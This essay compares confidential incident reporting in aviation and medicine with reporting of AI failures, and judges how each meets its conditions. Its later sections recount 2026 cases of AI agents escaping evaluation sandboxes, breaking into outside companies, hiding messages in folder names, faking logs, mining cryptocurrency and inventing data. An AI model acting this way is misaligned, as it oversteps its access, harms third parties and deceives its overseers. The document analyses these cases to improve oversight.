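# Why confidential incident reporting is harder for AI than for aviation and medicine

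## How confidential reporting works in aviation and medicine

Confidential incident reporting lets an industry learn from mishaps that only the people who saw them would otherwise know about. A pilot, nurse or mechanic tells an organisation what went wrong. The organisation knows who sent the report, but it keeps the name from everyone else and passes on the lesson. Some of these incidents caused harm, and many were near misses that could have.

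The United States has run a confidential incident reporting system for aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), since 1976. Hospitals have tried to do the same with less success, and people who want confidential reporting for artificial intelligence often start from ASRS too. How much of ASRS can be applied to AI depends on why it works for pilots, which is partly explained by the crash that led to its creation.

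On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 crashed into Mount Weather in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, a history of the accident by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces it to a misunderstood clearance. The controller cleared the flight for its approach 44 miles from the airport without giving a minimum altitude. The crew expected a controller to mention any altitude limit that mattered, so they started down to 1,800 feet. The controller assumed the crew were navigating for themselves and would keep clear of the ground. During the descent, the captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but the crew discussed it and decided the clearance overrode it.

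Six weeks before TWA Flight 514 crashed into Mount Weather, Virginia, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the same instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that the crew told their company, which quickly warned its other crews, but no other airline heard of the incident. In its report on the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) regretted that the earlier incident had not been subject to "uninhibited reporting" (quoted in US Deadly Events, *TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*).

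The TWA crash is usually blamed on the lack of a reporting channel, and that is mostly right, because a reporting system would have carried United's warning to TWA's pilots. But the NTSB also found that the Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots could misread "cleared for the approach". It listed the FAA's slowness to resolve the confusion, which the agency had known about for years, among the contributing factors. It is less clear that a reporting system would have made the FAA act sooner.

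The FAA first tried running a reporting programme itself, in May 1975. The programme drew few reports because the FAA also enforces the rules, as Cook and Woods (1998) explain in *A Tale of Two Stories*, their account of a workshop on patient safety. The FAA then turned to NASA, which employed specialists in human error and had no power to punish pilots. NASA's programme began operating on April 15, 1976, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In the first quarter, the staff received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alert bulletins, according to an early summary, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

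### What happens to one report

Suppose a pilot discovers in flight that two official charts disagree about which way to turn in a holding pattern, but nobody is hurt. Afterwards the pilot fills in the ASRS form, on paper or online. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) reproduces the form. It has an identification strip at the top for the pilot's name, address and telephone numbers and the date and type of event, followed by tick boxes for flying experience, weather, airspace and phase of flight, and then an open space for the pilot's account. NASA prints a warning on the form not to use it for accidents or crimes, which the programme excludes. Under an older edition of the rules, the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, NASA passed such reports to the authorities with the names still in them.

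Two analysts read every report. Hooey, who directed ASRS, gave the time limit as three days in 2021; NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, updated in March 2024, gives it as five working days. The limit may have been extended because intake rose by about a quarter between those years, to 106,087 reports in 2023. The analysts look first for hazards that need urgent attention. They also check whether anyone else has reported the same event, since a controller and two crews may each have seen part of it, and they combine matching reports into one record.

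Every report gets a broad category, but analysts select only some for full analysis. They may phone the people who filed these reports to clarify unclear details. They then code each event under fixed headings, such as aircraft, phase of flight and contributing factors, so that researchers can later find all similar cases.

The analysts then de-identify the report by removing names and any other details that could identify the person or the company. They do this by hand because a detail that is harmless in one report can identify someone in another. They also make dates and times less precise. NASA mails the identification strip back to the reporter, deletes its own copy of the information on it, and finally destroys the original report.

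The strip makes ASRS confidential rather than anonymous. Anonymous reporting protects the sender more surely, because the receiver never knows who sent the report, but the receiver then can't telephone the sender or return a receipt. Pilots want the receipt because the FAA offers limited immunity from penalties to people who report an inadvertent violation in time. Once NASA has returned the strip, it no longer holds a name that anyone could demand, so the report is in effect anonymous, and the form promises "complete reporter anonymity". NASA states that it has never breached a reporter's identity. This is the operator's own claim, but Cook and Woods also knew of no breach in the first two decades.

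ASRS staff send an alert bulletin about an urgent hazard to whoever can fix it, and a "For Your Information" notice about a lesser one. In 2023, for example, ASRS sent a notice about charts that disagreed on a holding pattern at a navigation beacon. An FAA office replied that it had found the discrepancy and expected corrected charts by early October. De-identified records go into a searchable public database. Every month NASA also publishes excerpts from reports in a newsletter, CALLBACK, so that pilots can learn from one another's mistakes and see that somebody reads what they send.

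According to the anniversary issue of NASA's CALLBACK, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts by April 2026, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. Most reports lead to no immediate change. Any value they have comes later, when someone searches the database to answer a question.

### Stories before counts

Hooey says explicitly that ASRS is not a system for whistleblowing, accountability or enforcement. A whistleblower accuses somebody and usually wants something done about them, whereas an ASRS reporter explains an event, often including their own part in it. The staff want to know why it happened, not who did it. This makes people candid, but it also makes ASRS poorly suited to catching wrongdoing, which it was not designed to do.

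Charles Billings, the physician who designed ASRS and ran it in its early years, held that the value of incident reports lies in their narratives. "Counting doesn't work", he told the 1997 workshop that Cook and Woods describe. One reason is that nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, so a rise in reports may reflect more danger or only more willingness to report. Incentives also distort the figures. When air traffic control began to detect automatically any aircraft that strayed from its assigned altitude, pilots had a new motive to report such lapses and claim immunity. The reports that followed were monotonous, but in them pilots explained how the aircraft came to stray, which the detector couldn't record, and several airlines changed their procedures as a result.

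Erik Hollnagel, a specialist in human performance, told the workshop about an industrial reporting system that people did use but from which the industry learned very little. Its staff assigned each report to a category and then worked from the categories. Two events that looked alike could have quite different causes, and the details that distinguished them were in the narratives the staff had set aside. ASRS also has an elaborate coding scheme, but its analysts use the codes to find narratives, which they then read.

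Billings's maxim against counting is a little stricter than his own practice. In response to a freedom of information request about congestion near airports, the ASRS team examined its reports and found that near mid-air collisions appeared most likely in the busiest controlled areas. The finding was unwelcome at the FAA, which was then promoting those areas as the safest places in the air. By Billings's account, people inside the FAA responded with what amounted to an attempt to strip reporters of their immunity, and Congress had to step in. So numbers drawn from voluntary reports can point to where a problem is, even if they can't give its rate.

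### Medicine's versions

In an American hospital, staff normally report an incident to their employer. Under a 2005 federal law, the hospital can also send its reports to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that gathers reports from many hospitals and analyses them under legal protection. In England and Wales, a government report in 2000 led to the National Reporting and Learning System, which began gathering data in 2003 (Sujan, 2016). The health service in England has since replaced it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, copied ASRS most closely. In 2000 it signed an agreement with NASA to build a similar Patient Safety Reporting System.

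All of these systems miss a great deal. The best recent measure for the United States is *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG). Reviewers examined the medical records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, found 299 cases of harm and asked the hospitals whether they had captured 266 of them. The hospitals had missed 49%, as Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports, and for another 16% it was unclear whether they had captured the harm.

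Even this overstates how much staff report. The inspector general counted an event as captured if any of a hospital's surveillance systems had picked it up. Manual review of records detected about two-thirds of the captured events, according to OR Manager (2025), and staff reports account for only part of the rest. TechTarget sees progress in the fall from the 86% that the inspector general found in 2012 to the 49%. There may be some, but a count that includes every kind of surveillance will look better than one that depends on people filing reports. Hospitals also tend not to pass reports on to outside authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they passed on 5 of the 15 captured events that they were required to report.

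The reports that hospital staff do file often contain little information. A questioner at the 1997 workshop said that in some states lawyers could obtain half or more of all hospital incident reports for civil cases, so hospitals told staff to record only bare facts. If a patient fell and said "I slipped on water", the nurse could quote the patient but was told not to conclude that there was water on the floor. The questioner asked whether such a system could produce what ASRS produces, and Billings answered, "Absolutely not." He thought that a hospital that limits the narrative loses the data before it receives the report.

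Hospitals can underreport incidents and still collect more reports than they can use. A hospital physician writing for the Society of Hospital Medicine extrapolated from his own hospital to estimate 30 million reports nationwide, at a cost of $2.4 billion in staff time, and judged that most of this work yielded no useful insight. *Incident reporting and patient safety*, an editorial in a medical journal, takes up Billings's point and calls the monthly counts that hospital risk managers produce largely uninformative. More reports alone would not help hospitals much if nobody with the right knowledge has time to read them.

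### What the aviation model relies on

Billings warned the doctors at the workshop that success was much less certain in medicine than it had been in aviation. His reasons and the record since then suggest that a system modeled on ASRS needs to meet seven conditions.

- A recognisable event. Aviation has assigned altitudes, minimum distances and clearances, so a pilot usually knows when something has gone wrong even if no one is hurt. Hospital staff often don't. In a fifth of the cases for which hospitals explained to the inspector general why they had missed the harm, they answered that they could not tell it apart from the patient's illness.

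- A trained witness. Anyone may write to ASRS, but of the 8,846 reports that came in during February 2026, pilots sent about 69%, and flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent most of the rest. These people know what normal looks like.

- A reason to report. Immunity is the obvious one, and Billings thought it was not the main one. He had read the first 30,000 reports himself, and many pilots wrote pages more than immunity required. He also rejected the suggestion that pilots report because their own lives are at stake. He put it down to a sincere interest in safety and a belief that someone would use the report. He built the system, so he is a friendly witness, but unrequired pages are decent evidence.

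- A protected identity. This is easy when thousands of flights resemble one another and hard when an event is conspicuous. Billings recalled landing in Chicago and seeing a Boeing 747 stuck in the mud beside a runway, in full view of everyone. He would have hated, he said, to have to disguise that report.

- A trusted receiver. NASA can't fine anyone or suspend a licence. Independence of this kind has limits, since the FAA pays for ASRS and grants the immunity. What saved the system in the quarrel over congested airspace, Billings believed, was the agreement that its founders had built up beforehand among pilots, airlines and the other groups with a stake in it.

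- Experts who can interpret the report. Participants at the workshop stressed that reading a report takes at least as much expertise as writing one. ASRS employs many retired pilots, and because their knowledge goes stale it has brought in newer ones from the cockpit in rotation. In 1997 the whole operation cost about two million dollars a year for 35,000 to 40,000 reports.

- Someone able to act. ASRS has no authority to correct anything and depends on others to do it. An older edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* shows that between 24% and 36% of alerts and notices drew a reply in each year from 1999 to 2006. Silence need not mean inaction, but it leaves the staff unable to tell. In the case of Flight 514 the FAA had the power to act and had received the warnings, and it changed its procedures so that controllers would state altitude restrictions on such approaches only after the crash.

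## Deciding what counts as a reportable AI failure

Every airline flight has an operating envelope, the stated limits within which it counts as safe. Controllers assign its altitude and keep it a minimum distance from other aircraft, and the manufacturer has shown the aircraft to be safe only within certain speeds and weights. A pilot who crosses one of these limits has something to report even if the flight lands normally.

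In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes a mistake he made while flying. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out of a block of controlled airspace, and he thought he had clearance to enter. He flew through a corner of it without consequence, but still sent a report to ASRS. He didn't need to work out how dangerous the flight had been to know that it was reportable, because he had crossed the airspace's boundary.

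Sean McGregor took aviation as one of his models when he set up the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) explains that an aviation event is an accident if it causes substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident if it substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly put out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns them. He adds that aviation accidents share "a well-defined operational context", whereas people can apply intelligent systems to anything.

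### Models without a fixed use

A developer trains a general-purpose model without knowing what people will do with it. One customer may use it to draft contracts and another to run commands on a server. Developers publish rules about what their models should refuse, but those rules don't cover when a model's answers are safe to rely on. Whether an invented contract clause counts as a failure depends on what the customer asked for, who checked the draft and whether anybody signed it.

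Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that without a mature standard to measure against, the industry's ordinary practice becomes the baseline. Their title comes from research on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had openly documented erosion in the seals of the booster rockets for years, and each flight that returned safely made the erosion look more acceptable. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are at greater risk of this because these companies have so little operating experience to derive standards from. But NASA had mature procedures and its engineers recorded the erosion, so while clear limits help people see a deviation, they don't guarantee that anyone will treat it as one.

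Medicine, like AI, lacks aviation's clarity about what counts as a failure, because a patient may get worse from the disease or from the treatment. But doctors can compare a patient with the usual course of the illness, and some errors, such as operating on the wrong leg, are obvious whatever the illness. Failures are even harder to define for a general-purpose model, because nobody can describe the usual course of a task that a user has just made up.

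### What the laws make reportable

Legislators have dealt with this mostly by listing kinds of harm. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
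- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 to report a death and 15 to report anything else. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition of a reportable incident with others and finds that it covers only harm that has already happened, leaving out near misses. If a hospital's AI system gave a patient with a heart attack low priority and a nurse noticed in time, the provider would have nothing to report, although ASRS was built to collect reports of such near misses in aviation.

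According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the duty will apply to providers of high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. General-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, have a separate reporting template.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers. Its term is "critical safety incident", and it lists four kinds, each of which leaves something out:

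- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and death or bodily injury results. A theft that injures nobody doesn't count.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, gives the threshold as injury to 50 or more people or $1 billion in damage. A failure that stops just short of this doesn't count.
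- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results. A model that escapes and damages only computers doesn't count.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Here nobody need have come to harm, so some near misses qualify. But the deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

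California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. LexBlog notes that developers don't have to report incidents with models too small to qualify as frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition of a reportable incident. An earlier version of the act tied reporting to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage.

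There is a reasonable case for setting a high threshold in a law that penalises failure to report. Companies need to know exactly when they must report, and trivial reports could easily overwhelm a state office. Aviation also limits compulsory reporting to accidents and the most serious incidents, and ASRS collects the rest from volunteers. California's law resembles the compulsory part of that arrangement, but the state has no voluntary system to go with it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending the compulsory duty to near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. That would require a much more precise definition of a near miss than anyone has written. A voluntary system could use a vague definition, since nobody would break the law by misreading it, but people would still have to recognise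 that they had seen a failure.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face was the first to notice, from a pattern among its security alarms, which it sorts with a language model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of agents, but the company did not know which model powered them. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

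The agents belonged to OpenAI, which explains in its technical report on the incident that they were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They worked in a sandbox that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet, but it was connected to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and between July 11 and 13 they took over parts of its systems.

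*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out that it was responsible for an attack on Hugging Face. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Staff saw no link to Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the AI agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack.

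In May, agents at OpenAI began leaving one another notes in Artifactory, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. An internal team observed both behaviours around that time. On June 27 a security tool flagged agents that were scanning the research network for open connections. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of the system. They took that copy offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told Artifactory's maker about the flaw. The cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and within a day agents had found another way out.

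Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The sandbox was an operating envelope with a boundary about as clear as the edge of Accascina's airspace, and OpenAI's staff saw agents cross it, so the lack of an envelope doesn't explain the failure. They seem to have handled each crossing as an ordinary problem for a security team, such as a suspicious scan or an outage, and by that standard the response in early July was fairly good. OpenAI had no effective rule that an agent's escape from its sandbox counts as an event regardless of the damage it does.

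California had no such rule either. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and nobody has suggested damage anywhere near a billion dollars. That left the provision on deception, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

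The wording Sidhu and colleagues quote is narrower than KQED's account suggests. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but ExploitGym tests hacking. According to the outside investigation, agents also faked parts of their activity logs. A determined regulator might have argued that this was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, but would then have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which there is no agreed way to measure.

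It makes sense to exempt evaluations, because developers run them to provoke bad behaviour, and having to report every instance would penalise those who test carefully. The exemption makes much less sense when an evaluation affects another company's servers. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion publicly on July 21, although California law did not require it to, and GovAI notes that it also notified EU authorities. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

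### Failures already in the records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review began on July 23, and by the next day staff had found six runs, about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest case dated from April. The two that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

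Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. Claude therefore got out without forcing its way, unlike OpenAI's agents. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

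Anthropic had evidence of the breaches for up to three months before anyone there recognised it. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, labels the breaches an incident on the ground that a malfunction directly led to unauthorised access. The OECD's definition also requires actual harm, but it includes harm to property without setting a minimum. According to The Next Web, neither these breaches nor a similar one that Meta disclosed triggered California's law.

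An earlier case shows how an AI failure can be mistaken for something else even after it is detected. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first took this for "a conventional security incident", perhaps caused by an outside attacker or a misconfigured network control.

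The violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its stored records of what the agent, ROME, had done. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the logs recorded it starting the actions responsible. It had diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining and, in one case, opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer. None of its tasks required either. This is the team's own account, but the matching times and logged commands are good evidence that the agent was the source.

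Like a doctor whose patient is getting worse, Alibaba's team couldn't identify the cause from the symptoms alone, which could have come from an outside attack or from its own system. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude usually knows who was flying. The team found the cause only because it had kept detailed traces and went back to them. It then published the finding in a long paper about training methods, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) covered it in March, more than two months later.

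### Writing limits for agents

One reply is that an agent doing a particular job can have an operating envelope even if a general-purpose model does not. Whoever sets up the job can list the systems the agent may access, the actions it may take and the money it may spend. Air traffic controllers do something similar when they assign an aircraft an altitude for one flight, which they may change a few minutes later.

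The summer's cases give this reply a good deal of support. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret it had to retrieve, and the company thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly said which systems were off limits. In ROME's case, the network already had limits, and the firewall detected violations without using any information about AI. If OpenAI had treated any unauthorised internet access by an agent as a reportable event, it would have had one by May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

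Instructions alone are weaker than limits that other software enforces. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. It had recognised the limit but misjudged whether it applied. A firewall doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, and people can check its alerts later to learn what happened.

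Even enforced limits can fail to catch an agent that uses permitted access for an unintended purpose. When OpenAI's agents built their message board in May, they used credentials OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw. After OpenAI tightened the system, agents wrote messages in folder names, and a list of permitted actions would probably have included creating folders. Unlike an aircraft, an agent under pressure to finish a task may look for gaps in what it is cleared to do. The first attempt OpenAI describes came from an agent whose spreadsheet task depended on files it couldn't reach.

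Tighter limits also produce more alarms. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people must check large numbers of alerts, and that the burden will probably grow. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It would help to require a report only when an agent gets past a restriction or persistently tries to. This rule would still miss the message board but would catch the escapes in May and June.

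The harder problem is that AI companies mostly set their own limits, whereas a pilot's clearance comes from a controller and a regulator approves the aircraft's certified limits. An AI company that keeps seeing harmless violations can decide that the limit was too strict. Sometimes it will be right, but Challenger's managers also thought they were learning from experience, and an outsider who sees only the revised limit can't tell whether the change was justified. Developers would at least need to record each change and the violations that preceded it.

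Criteria such as entering a forbidden system or setting off an alarm catch few failures by AI that only gives advice. A chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose does neither. If the patient then gets worse, the cause may be the advice or the illness, and the patient may never mention the chatbot to the doctor. Some of these harms will show up only in statistics. The others can be reported only if somebody suspects the advice.

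## Who sees an AI failure, and what reason they have to report it

If an aircraft strays from its assigned altitude, two trained pilots and a controller will probably know, and each knows where to send a report. When an AI system fails, there may be no witness, or the witness may be a customer, a company that built a product on the model, an engineer reading logs months later, or a stranger whose website an AI agent used.

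In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They left roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). SiliconANGLE also reports that a moderator found the posts in June and began deleting them, and that the agents responded by creating backup pages. The moderator could see the posts but not the traces that would have shown whose agents were writing them.

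OpenAI had the traces. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Fortune* that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the agents on the wiki for weeks. The public learned of the agents only in September, after researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Three groups had each seen part of the same failure, but no reporting system existed to combine what they had seen.

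### What people outside the developer can see

A user sees a model's answer but often not how the model arrived at it. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that, while looking for earnings figures, found exposed API keys (passwords that let one program use another) and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the source it had failed to reach. Anyone who received that answer would have had no reason to complain until they checked it. In a hospital, a nurse or pharmacist may notice a wrong prescription before the patient takes the drug, but many people who ask a chatbot for advice have no trained person to check the answer.

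Users who do notice a failure can report it to the company or to a public collection such as the AI Incident Database. Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that these collections often lack the details needed to learn from a failure. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society groups. China has gone further than most countries by requiring providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems.

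OpenAI also looks for problems that users haven't reported. It uses models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood was getting worse, then checks whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. It searches only the conversations of users whose settings let the company use their data. The method should find users whom ChatGPT annoyed, but it will miss anyone who was happy with figures that ChatGPT made up.

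Deployers know what the system was supposed to do, which developers often don't. If an agent deletes a folder, the customer can tell whether anyone wanted it deleted, but may not be able to work out how it happened. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their logs would let them reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials and outside contacts. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes safety alerts that customers can receive when an agent may have misread its instructions in a consequential task. An alert means only that someone should review what the agent did, and OpenAI warns that its monitoring can miss problems. A deployer that finds a problem can tell the developer, but California's reporting duty doesn't apply to the deployer unless it is also a frontier developer.

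A deployer with enough expertise can detect many of its AI agents' failures. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, examined 122 test runs of AI agents and found 19 cases, in 10 of the runs, where an agent had gone beyond the limits of the test. Most of the cases came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. AISI published the cases itself. Few businesses that buy an AI agent to handle invoices have the expertise to find and report such cases.

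Outside researchers depend on what agents leave in public. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, studied the records of a web security service that scans pages on request. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents using the service to get round limits on their internet access. Some dated back to at least March 6, at least two months before the previously known incidents. The researchers linked at least part of the activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI, but they had to grade their evidence by confidence because they didn't have the developer's traces.

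Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and were using them to probe Hugging Face's servers as early as May 13, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event, though researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what it had described. An outsider with a finding like this can write to OpenAI, which has a form for security incidents and a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for finding security flaws). The bounty is for flaws in OpenAI's own systems, so it isn't an obvious place to report that OpenAI's agents are misusing somebody else's.

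Victims have the clearest interest in reporting but often the least information. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in but couldn't tell whose model was responsible, and some of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. Sidhu and colleagues write that when harm is spread over many people, developers and deployers may be unable to detect it, so detection depends on reports from those affected. Those people would have to know that an AI system was involved.

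### Employees, and the channel OpenAI gave them

The developer's employees are the closest equivalent to a flight crew. They have the traces, know how the model usually behaves, and can stop a run. But unlike a pilot, they aren't present as events happen. One unreleased OpenAI model correctly answered a question about large lakes, then uploaded a file to the internet to cite as its source. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates this to October 2025, and Financial Express's *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the date of discovery as May 25, 2026. It seems that for about seven months, nobody at OpenAI had seen what the model did.

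OpenAI (2024) listed managers, human resources, the legal team and a hotline that accepted anonymous reports as general channels for staff concerns. A later revision made AI safety concerns a separate category, with unsafe model outputs among the examples, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. In its current policy, OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it came from good intent and sound reasoning. If it did, disagreement alone "does not mean something has gone wrong". This is fair advice about a dispute, but an employee who has seen something odd and can't tell whether it matters might read it as a reason to wait. A pilot can write to ASRS without first deciding whether an event matters.

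On September 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a channel for the behaviour of the models themselves, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The process has four steps:

- Any employee may flag a case and ask for public disclosure.
- Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs further investigation.
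- Investigators work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anybody outside the company and whether to publish.
- They put the case on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that complex cases have no fixed timetable.

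OpenAI released six reports along with the framework and said it would publish others even before it had fully fixed the behaviour they describe. This is an improvement on its earlier practice, which it concedes was ad hoc. OpenAI had discovered at least three of the six cases on May 25, nearly four months before it published them. A time limit also gives the employee who flagged a case a deadline to hold the company to.

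The channel is weak because the employer receives the reports and decides what outsiders hear. In the wiki episode, Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew about the failure and chose not to disclose it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Under the new framework, an employee could have flagged the wiki posts as misalignment without having to call them a breach, which would have helped. But the company could still have decided not to publish them because they were too similar to earlier cases.

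Hospital staff are in a similar position, since their reports normally go to an employer that seldom passes them on. At OpenAI, the people who receive a flag can also read the traces and change the model, which ASRS can't do for an aircraft. An internal channel is therefore a good way to get problems fixed, but it does little to help other companies learn from them. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep failures quiet.

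### Models that run out of the developer's sight

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers, and the developer receives no traces from those copies. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should therefore cover the whole deployment supply chain, meaning everyone between the developer and the person who uses the product.

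Aircraft makers don't see every flight, so they rely on airlines, crews and mechanics to tell them what goes wrong. A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers could likewise report failures to the model's developer. Reporting is harder when no such company is involved. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. Whoever released such a worm would have no wish to report it, and the victims would see an intrusion without knowing what was behind it.

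OpenAI could trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents because it had access to their files. If the agents had been running on downloaded weights, no developer could have traced it, and Hugging Face might still not know the source. A better form or a more trusted receiver won't remove this difference from aviation. The difference makes reports from deployers and victims more important, even though they know less.

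### How many witnesses a system needs

Automated monitors raised most of the incidents in a 2025 cloud-service study by Yan and others, which Sidhu and colleagues cite. People reported the other 38.3%. In such services, a monitor can detect a crash or a slow response without understanding what the model wrote, but it would probably be worse at detecting bad advice. The percentage also excludes incidents that neither a person nor a monitor noticed.

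Wei and Heim use the word "coverage" for the range of people from whom a system seeks reports. Their best example comes from aviation, where a 2015 study by Dolbeer estimated that the FAA's reporting systems received reports of 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least 10 others contributed. Employees of the FAA's air traffic organisation were the only source for 7% of the reports in the database, and they added details to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere.

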